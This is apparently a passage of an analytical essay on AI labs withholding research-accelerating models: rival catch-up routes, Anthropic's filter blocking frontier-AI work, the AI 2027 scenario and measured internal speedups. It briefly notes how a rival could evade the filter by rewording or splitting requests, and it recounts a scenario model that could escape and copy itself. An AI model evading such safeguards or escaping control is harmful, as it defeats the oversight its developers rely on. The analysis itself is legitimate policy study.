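Spending also suggests how far the labs are from the threshold. If a lab spends its budget efficiently, an input's share of that budget shows how strongly research output responds to it. For AI assistants, the paper multiplies that share by a factor for how well a smarter assistant substitutes for more assistants, which older Epoch AI estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. At the high end of that range, assistants would have to take about half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. At the low end, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. According to the paper, the actual share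 is probably still well below that of staff or experiments. This is a rough check, because the factor combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a lab whose AI discovers them faster would still have to wait for chips. An appendix to the economics paper suggests instead that labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and that a lab short of compute would look for different ones. We can't tell from the historical record what such a lab would have found.

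Phil Trammell, an economist who works with Epoch AI, argues in a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that constraints on parallel work could also delay a technological singularity, even after AI has taken over R&D. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, a thousand AI researchers cannot finish the series a thousand times sooner than one could.

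However, better judgement could get more out of the same chips. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Past data may also be a poor guide, because the unfavourable historical estimates largely rely on years when AI did little of the research. These include a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation. In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors worked out how several loops combine, and Cunningham's paper takes its condition for the money loop from theirs.

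A lab with plenty of chips on order can wait to see whether a bottleneck will limit the speedup, while a lab that gives up its customers to speed up research is betting that it won't.

### How rivals get the speedup

Even a compounding speedup helps A only while B lacks it. B can use A's released model in its own research, train on that model's outputs, hire A's staff, or build equally good tools itself. The table uses the earlier example, in which A has a multiplier of 3 and B starts at 1.5, three ordinary months behind. B's gains are invented to show how the routes differ.

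| What B gets | Effect on B | Longest delay for A after 6 months | Longest delay for A after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiplier stays at 1.5 | 3.75 months | 6 months |
| A's released model as a research tool | Multiplier rises to 2 at once | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Outputs of A's model to train on | Single jump of two ordinary months | 2.75 months | 5 months |
| A's staff | Multiplier rises to 2 after three months | 3.4 months | 4.9 months |
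| Equally good tools of its own | Multiplier rises to 3 after three months | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |

The 2026 blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the first two leaks. When a lab releases a model, other developers can use it to automate research or distil its outputs, which "decreases the lead of the leading actor". The author thinks this is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models, but guesses that the benefits to safety and public understanding outweigh it.

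A's public model is of little use to B as a research tool if it only matches what B already has. Distillation, or training on A's outputs, moves B towards that model but does not by itself take B past it, so a rival that relied on distillation alone would never force A to respond. B could still use distillation to fix particular weaknesses, and each new release from A would give B more to learn from.

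Withholding a model does not stop staff from leaving. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* noted that the engineer Clive Chan moved from OpenAI's custom chip programme to Anthropic in June 2026. Staff who move take their experience with them, including what they learned from unreleased models.

Withholding cannot stop B from building its own tools either, and in the table this does A the most lasting damage. Once both labs have a multiplier of 3, A's lead stays at 5.25 ordinary months. A's lead ends up the same if its own speedup fades after three months while B stays at 1.5. But A can then hold a model for 4.2 months instead of 2.6, because B is moving more slowly. So A should worry more about B catching up in research speed than about its own speedup fading.

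The blog post's preferred policy goes further than matching. Labs would release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. The policy is meant to reduce the risks of a hidden gap between internal and public models, but it would also remove any head start that A gets from its own model.

### Selling a model but blocking its use for AI research

A could instead sell its new model and refuse to let customers use it to build competing models, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's restriction was originally hidden, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes its methods, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls this the damaging part of Anthropic's safety plans.

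Under Anthropic's published revised terms, automated filters called classifiers screen for requests about building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training across many chips, or AI chip design. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers them goes to the most recent Opus model instead, and the user sees a notice. Through the programming interface, the request fails and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen to fall back to another model. A separate classifier screens for distillation attempts.

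Anthropic says it worries that Claude could speed up developers who build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as arguing that the filters avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Transformer points out that a company protecting its profits would do much the same. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors even if its motive is partly commercial.

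Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the hidden version "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports a fear that the hidden version would interfere with AI research in the public interest. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026), who had trained small AI models for his own travel app, argued that the line between frontier research and ordinary product development is getting harder to draw. A notice would tell him when the filter had mistaken him for a rival lab, but it would not prevent the mistake.

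The filters on Fable seem to hurt Anthropic's business only slightly. Anthropic told customers that more than 95% of Fable sessions triggered none of them. However, the filters require Anthropic to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable for that reason.

There is little evidence that the block slows competitors down. Anthropic estimated that the block's original version would affect only a tiny share of traffic, but that does not show how much a determined rival would lose. The system card has a section on attempts to break Fable's cybersecurity safeguards but no equivalent section for the AI-development block. Transformer reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past Fable's safeguards within a few hours. It does not specify which safeguards, so this is only indirect evidence about the AI-development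 block. The executive summary of the September card for Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra safeguards and does not mention AI development.

The design also limits what the block can achieve. Because the notice is visible, a rival can learn which requests trigger the filter and could then reword them or split the work into innocent-looking pieces. Most coding falls outside the filter, including much of the routine programming that a rival lab needs. When the filter catches a request in the apps, the rival still gets help from Opus, so it loses only the difference between Opus and Fable.

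A partial block may still be worth having. In the example above, B's use of A's model cuts A's permitted delay after a year from 6 months to 4.5. A block that prevented half of B's gain would raise the delay to 5.25 months, and A would keep nearly all its sales. Withholding the model altogether would be justified only if the remaining 0.75 months, the freed compute and the secrecy were together worth more than the lost revenue.

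## What the AI 2027 scenario and interviewed researchers expect

The calculations so far show when withholding a model could benefit a lab, but not whether a lab would do it. The best evidence available in advance is what informed people predict. AI 2027 is unusually specific. It follows a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, month by month as AI speeds up its research, and gives the research multiplier at most steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a prediction, not as advice. They considered their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought the events of 2027, when OpenBrain does most of its withholding, could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

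### OpenBrain's releases

In late 2025 OpenBrain sells a model called Agent-0 and is developing Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 is speeding up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. Several rivals have released models that match or beat Agent-0, including one that anyone can download. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late in 2026, just as competitors seem to be catching up again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for customers to adapt.

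In AI 2027, OpenBrain changes its policy in January 2027 and decides not to release its new model, Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers and copy itself. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. Agent-3 follows in March, and OpenBrain expects to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future.

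In July, the trailing American labs release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini the same month in response. It is weaker than Agent-3 and costs a tenth as much, but it is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee and far better than any other model on sale.

| Date | Model | Research multiplier | What OpenBrain does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Releases it after rivals catch up with Agent-0 |
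| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini | About 2 | Releases it as rivals close in again |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Withholds it |
| March to June 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 | Withholds it |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | At least 10 | Releases it after rivals approach Agent-2 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Withholds it |

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing, the company starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. In December it gives senior politicians, officials and military leaders access to Agent-5, and offers a wider circle in government, business and the media various smaller AIs that Agent-5 has designed. The public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028, after OpenBrain produces a safety case showing that the model would refuse malicious requests.

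### When OpenBrain withholds and when it answers

In AI 2027, OpenBrain never leaves a stronger rival model unanswered for long, and it responds when rivals catch up even with a multiplier of 10. It withholds Agent-2 and Agent-3 for months, but the scenario mentions no rival with a better public model during that time. AI 2027 therefore depicts a lab that uses its lead to delay releases, not one that falls behind in public and accepts the loss of customers.

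The speedup makes the July release easy. If each multiplier applies from the month it appears in the story, the earlier formula for total speed gives OpenBrain about 17 ordinary months of progress between January and the end of June. Rivals that reach Agent-2's level in July are only six calendar months late, but they are about 17 ordinary months of progress behind. A small model can be much less capable than Agent-3 and still outperform theirs.

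OpenBrain could also have released Agent-2, which would have roughly matched the new competition. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why it chooses Agent-3-mini. Cost is a likely reason, because a model that costs a tenth as much to run can answer ten times as many requests with the same serving compute. They also don't say how OpenBrain makes its small models, though Dean expects distillation to fit the same abilities into much smaller models.

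A drawback of releasing Agent-3-mini is that the trailing labs could use it in their own research, since it is far better than anything they have. In the earlier example, a rival that got this kind of help cut A's permitted delay after a year by a quarter. The scenario does not follow the trailing American labs closely enough to show whether Agent-3-mini speeds them up.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public, but Chinese spies steal the model in February 2027 with the help of an insider's credentials. OpenBrain's main Chinese rival starts using it for research, and by August that rival is two months behind.

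OpenBrain also faces little financial pressure. It loses no customers during the first half of 2027, and no investors complain. By August the White House is drawing up contingency plans to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. A lab with that backing would not need sales to get its next chips. But the plans are only for use if America's lead is threatened, so a lab could hardly count on them when deciding whether to skip a release.

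### Whether sales could triple with the best models kept inside

Without such help, OpenBrain has to pay for chips while earning nothing from its best models. Dean forecast how a leading lab would divide its compute in this situation. In the table below, the last two rows are in millions of Nvidia H100 equivalents, and the final row is his serving share multiplied by his total.

| Share of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
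|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running AI research assistants | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
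| Total compute (millions of chips) | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Serving compute (millions of chips) | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, customers' share of the leading lab's compute falls by more than half, but the number of chips serving them keeps growing until the last quarter of 2027, when it drops by about a tenth. The lab gets compute for experiments mostly by giving customers a smaller share of each new delivery of chips. This works only because its total compute grows 60-fold in three years. A lab whose supply grew more slowly would have to cut existing service to make the same shift.

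Dean regards this split as a best guess. He has more confidence in his revenue and cost projections, which he calls uncertain but informed, though he warns that both depend heavily on the scenario's rapid gains in capability. He projects that the lab will take in $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, and spend $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion on compute in those years. Revenue first exceeds compute spending in 2026 and is 40% higher in 2027. The 2027 margin may be smaller, because his quarterly figures for compute spending that year add up to $120 billion.

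Serving capacity would not rule out $140 billion in revenue. Average serving compute in 2027 is about 1.6 times its 2026 level, while revenue is 3.1 times as high, so revenue per unit of serving compute has to nearly double. Small models that are ten times cheaper could make this possible if customers paid for the work done rather than the computing used.

The timing of OpenBrain's revenue growth is harder to explain. Until July 2027 the best models it sells are Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini, both from 2026. Dean puts its run rate at $50 billion at the end of 2026, though $45 billion of revenue in a year of steady tripling would imply nearer $75 billion. If sales stayed flat until Agent-3-mini came out, OpenBrain would need a run rate of $205 billion to $230 billion in the second half of 2027 to reach the scenario's revenue for the year, roughly three to five times the June level. That is steep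 but not absurd, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. But Anthropic released new models throughout that period, while OpenBrain would have to make the jump with one small model.

Sales might keep growing in the first half of the year. The forecasting group FutureSearch, whose work Dean cites, projected $100 billion of annual revenue by mid-2027. It found that the fastest-growing companies have been getting from $1 billion to $100 billion in less and less time. Doing it in four years would be a record but would fit the trend. Even if OpenBrain's run rate doubled smoothly from $50 billion to $100 billion by the end of June, it would still need to average about $208 billion in the second half.

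Dean defended the $140 billion figure in an online discussion, where he posts as romeo. He explained that AI 2027 describes a single plausible path on the faster side of what the team expected, not a median forecast, and that OpenBrain stands for whichever lab is in the lead, not for OpenAI. He thought the figure might even be conservative if one accepts the scenario's progress in capability, and that OpenBrain could plausibly turn its long lead into a large market share.

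Dean's argument works for the abilities of models that OpenBrain sells. Customers can't pay for Agent-2 or the full Agent-3, and a lead brings in market share only once it reaches a product. He also based his revenue forecast on OpenAI's growth between 2023 and 2024, rather than a schedule of releases. He slowed that growth gradually and assumed that AI agents would attract customers willing to pay high prices. His compute forecast includes delayed releases in 2027, but his revenue forecast doesn't subtract any sales lost to the delays. If withholding models cut forecast sales by a seventh, revenue would only just cover $120 billion of compute, leaving nothing for staff or other expenses.

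Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, predicts that even leading labs probably won't release many new models during a period of very fast progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he writes that "they'd rather spend those resources exploding faster". One release between January and December 2027 would be consistent with this prediction. He presents the article as his own opinions but introduces the prediction with "we think", so it is unclear how many of his colleagues agree.

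Dean's figures allow a rough estimate of how much those resources would help. When the lab cuts its serving share from 28% to 13%, the compute left for everything else rises by 21%. With the square-root returns used earlier, algorithmic progress becomes about 10% faster. Each month, that adds less than a tenth of an ordinary month of total progress at a multiplier of 1.5, but half a month at a multiplier of 10. So Alexander's reasoning becomes stronger as research speeds up, and it hardly applies to a lab whose AI gives it only a modest boost.

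Alexander argues that anyone offered the chance to invest in a superintelligence during such a takeoff would obviously accept. That may be true once a lab has a superintelligence to show investors, but OpenBrain needs money for chips well before then, while it is keeping its best results secret.

### How the scenario has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

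The scenario's overestimate of the lead matters more to a lab's release policy than the delay. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of the others, but the AI Futures Project judged that the real lead among the top American labs was more like zero to two months. With a two-month lead, rivals would approach Agent-2's level in about March 2027. OpenBrain would have to answer them when its multiplier was 4, and would have had Agent-2 to itself for two months instead of six. One reader of the grading questioned whether any company was in the lead, since different labs are ahead in different areas.

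Revenue has grown more than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario expected the leading company to be at $55 billion at the end of 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales had already passed that figure.

AI's speedup of research has lagged behind the scenario, which depicted a research multiplier of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was helping only about as much at the end of 2025 as it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. It attributed most of the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025.

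Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the speedup was only 17% of what the group had predicted for that point. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the speedup was growing at about the rate he had expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland added that the 17% figure described the pace of progress, not the size of the speedup, and that any estimate of the speedup is an educated guess because nobody can observe it directly. Newman corrected his article. The starting point still matters for a release decision, along with the rate, because a lab's gain from withholding a model this year depends on the speedup it has this year.

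Another reader of Newman's blog objected that AI 2027 contains two separate stories. In the first, progress continues steadily until early 2027, and in the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. The reader saw nothing in the first story that makes the second likely. Both the forecast of $140 billion in sales and OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 depend on the second story.

Real labs therefore have more revenue to lose by withholding models than OpenBrain did at the same stage, and they would gain less because their research speedup is smaller and their lead is shorter. This makes withholding less attractive than in the scenario, at least until the speedup grows.

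### What researchers expect labs to do

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

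The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI systems that can significantly speed up AI research or keep them internal. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from public or commercial release.

The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. But the results section reports that, of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers.

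Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the wording probably accounts for much of it. Someone who expects a lab to sell a weak version and keep the strong one could agree that labs will increasingly reserve their best systems, yet be counted in the mixed group. In the second count, ten expected withholding and six gave mixed answers, so at least one of the 17 must have expected public release or given no clear answer. The method may also matter, because Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into categories for the paper's charts, while Field identified the recurring arguments himself. Field and colleagues don't specify which method produced the 17. Ten of 20 is the safer figure for outright withholding.

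The researchers also counted how many transcripts contained each argument. One person could raise arguments on both sides.

| Arguments that labs will withhold | Transcripts | Arguments that labs will release | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would speed up competitors | 12 | Labs need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Compute is scarce, and research needs it | 10 | Governments might step in | 7 |
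| Others could copy the model or misuse it | 6 | Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers find valuable uses that labs would miss | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

The two most common arguments for withholding are that it keeps a research tool from competitors and that it frees compute, the same gains described at the start. The argument against withholding that bears most directly on a rival's release is about money. Some participants thought that no developer could afford to hold back while its competitors were releasing models. A start-up founder pointed out that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it, and concluded that "holding a model back is expensive".

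The interviewers never asked about a rival's stronger release, so no participant had to choose between losing customers and losing research time. A participant who expected labs to withhold research models might still have expected OpenBrain's response in July 2027. Participant 18, a PhD student, described almost exactly that response, expecting labs to keep a large model to themselves, partly to prevent others from distilling it, and to sell cheaper models distilled from it.

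Participants also thought labs inside large technology firms might find it easier to keep models internal than companies that depend on selling access to them. A researcher at a frontier lab saw "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because labs know much less about every other field than they do about AI. If so, a lab that stopped selling access to its models would miss out on valuable uses it could not have found itself.

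Lab staff and academics disagreed mainly about whether the speedup will come. Most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews and mentioned compute as a limit in 11. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

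Each group had reasons for its leaning. Lab researchers had watched progress overturn earlier objections, and their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics risked looking like cranks if they raised it. Sceptics noted that labs depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate. Participants at labs acknowledged that people who strongly believe in fast progress often leave academia to join a lab. The paper's text doesn't report a similar split over whether labs would withhold their models.

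The 11 current and former lab employees were all research scientists. They know how useful the models are in research, but release decisions also depend on finance and sales, and the paper lists no one from a lab's commercial side. Recruitment through papers and workshops on self-improvement probably favoured people who take fast progress seriously. Field coded the arguments alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way.

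The interviews are not fully independent of AI 2027. Before asking about release, the interviewers asked participants whether they had read the scenario and how it compared with their own expectations. Participants who had read it already had an example of a lab withholding a research model. But two participants mentioned labs keeping models internal as a milestone before the interviewers asked about release.

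### Whether $100,000 of compute could replace $1 million of salary

Participant 10, a former research scientist at a frontier lab, thought AI research is so valuable that labs will gain more from using their models than from selling them, because "$100,000 in compute resources might be worth $1,000,000" in researchers' salaries. Field and colleagues added the reference to salaries.

Taken at face value, Participant 10's ratio of ten dollars' worth of research for each dollar of compute favours withholding, since Dean forecasts that each dollar spent on serving customers in 2026 will bring in about four dollars of revenue.

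However, A can run AI research assistants and sell its model at the same time, so the relevant comparison is between the returns on the next dollar spent on each. Suppose A has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each. At Participant 10's ratio, A could match all their work with $100 million of compute. That is less than 1% of the $11 billion that Dean's lab spends on serving customers in 2026, so A would need to turn away almost no customers.

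If A moved the whole $11 billion to research assistants, it would have the equivalent of more than 100,000 extra researchers, all needing experiments to run. In the earlier calculation, a hundredfold increase in labour with fixed compute raised research output only two- to tenfold, unless labour could substitute well for compute. Dean keeps research assistants at 6% of compute throughout 2027 because with more of them the lab would have plenty of research labour but too little compute for experiments. So the ratio may be ten to one for the first assistants a lab runs but fall well below four to one long before the lab has moved all its customers' compute to them.

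The two returns also come in different forms. If A takes $100,000 of compute away from customers, it gives up about $400,000 in cash that it could have spent on chips. In exchange it gets research that would have cost $1 million to buy, but the research is worth that much only if A would otherwise have hired people to do it. The research may eventually earn far more than $400,000, but A has to pay its chip suppliers before then.

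## Measured speedups inside the labs

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing measurements of how AI changes their own research. The reported speedups range from 52-fold on one test to less than twofold for a whole company, mostly because the measurements cover different things. A lab deciding whether to withhold a model needs the company-wide figure, which is the smallest and the hardest to estimate.

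### How a speedup shrinks on the way

Suppose A's researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes them ten times as fast at it. They still need as long as before to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. A job that took ten hours now takes five and a half, so each researcher gets through 1.8 times as much. If AI speeds up a share a of the work k times, then

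speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research when it speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes half of researchers' time, they can't become more than twice as productive even if AI writes code instantly, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. To make them five times as productive, AI has to speed up more than 80% of their work.

Because of the compute limits described earlier, research speeds up less than researchers do, and total progress speeds up even less. The table shows all three speedups for two cases, assuming that research output rises with the square root of labour (an elasticity of substitution of 1) and that better algorithms account for half of normal progress.

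| | AI makes 50% of the work ten times as fast | AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Output per researcher | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| Research multiplier | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| Total speed | 1.17 | 1.65 |

These are illustrations, and a real lab could do better or worse. Researchers can recover some of the loss by doing more of the tasks that AI has sped up. But work that AI finishes quickly can also pile up waiting for a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers began producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

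### Code, polls and experiments at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures speed, because an engineer who let Claude write everything and spent the saved time checking it would reach 100% without getting any faster.

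Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for research output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as code written before 2025. Under that assumption, all the economic models he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude checked his mathematics.

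Amdahl's law makes the eightfold rise in code output hard to interpret. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, code output could rise no faster than research output. Someone who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double both, as Kwa and one of his readers discussed. So Anthropic's engineers must have spent nearly all their time coding before, or they now write longer code for the same job or code they would once have skipped.

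Some of the code Claude writes at Anthropic is work that people would have skipped. In April 2026 it shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of work overstates the gain, because Anthropic had not thought them worth that much of anyone's time.

A March 2026 poll of 130 research staff asked only about projects they would have worked on even without AI. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

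By October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated an average speedup of about 12-fold, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says these figures come from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

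Anthropic also runs the same test on every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. In terms of Amdahl's law, the test shows that k can be very large for tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, but it does not measure a, the share of research that consists of such tasks.

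Claude can sometimes handle a whole research project. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

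Humans still make most decisions about what to work on. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview picked a better next step than its researchers 64% of the time, but only across 129 moments the company had selected, in which the researcher was about to take a detour. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, Claude models judged Claude's suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So there is little sign yet that Claude's judgement could make up for a shortage of chips.

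### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

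Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then researched how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The sample probably missed work that leaves no written record, such as a conversation about which idea to try next.

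The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose its percentages matched shares of researchers' time before AI. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, researchers would be 1.35 times as productive. If Claude also doubled the speed of the work at AL3, they would be about 2.4 times as productive. Both cases fit the published index. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is therefore better evidence of rapid change than of how much faster research has become.

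### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

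By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours an agent spends on a dead end count the same as hours it spends solving a problem.

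OpenAI's data on agents' success rates are closer to what A would need to know. An AI classifier judged whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If many of these were open-ended research, where success is hard to define, the published rates may be too high for research as a whole.

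OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown significantly over the same period, so AI may not account for most of the increase. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures, and it did not estimate a company-wide speedup.

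### Trials with outside developers

A METR trial in early 2025 showed that people judge their own speed badly. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

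The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error in March 2026, their estimated fourfold gain was about 2.7-fold. But Anthropic's staff had far better tools than the developers and did different work, so their error could be larger or smaller.

METR then began a new trial but could not complete it. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), developers had become so reliant on AI that they refused to work without it, so METR could not form a proper control group. METR thought the data too compromised to give reliable results, and Bowley warns against online posts that cite the trial as proof of an 18% boost. The developers who refuse to give up AI are probably those who gain most from it, so a trial without them would tend to understate the speedup.

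Neither trial involved research at a frontier lab. But the 2025 result suggests that AI was not speeding up experienced programmers much at that time, so progress before late 2025 is a reasonable baseline for measuring what AI has added since.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic tracks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and its June 2026 system card reported that it had not. In August the company's risk report described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

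METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

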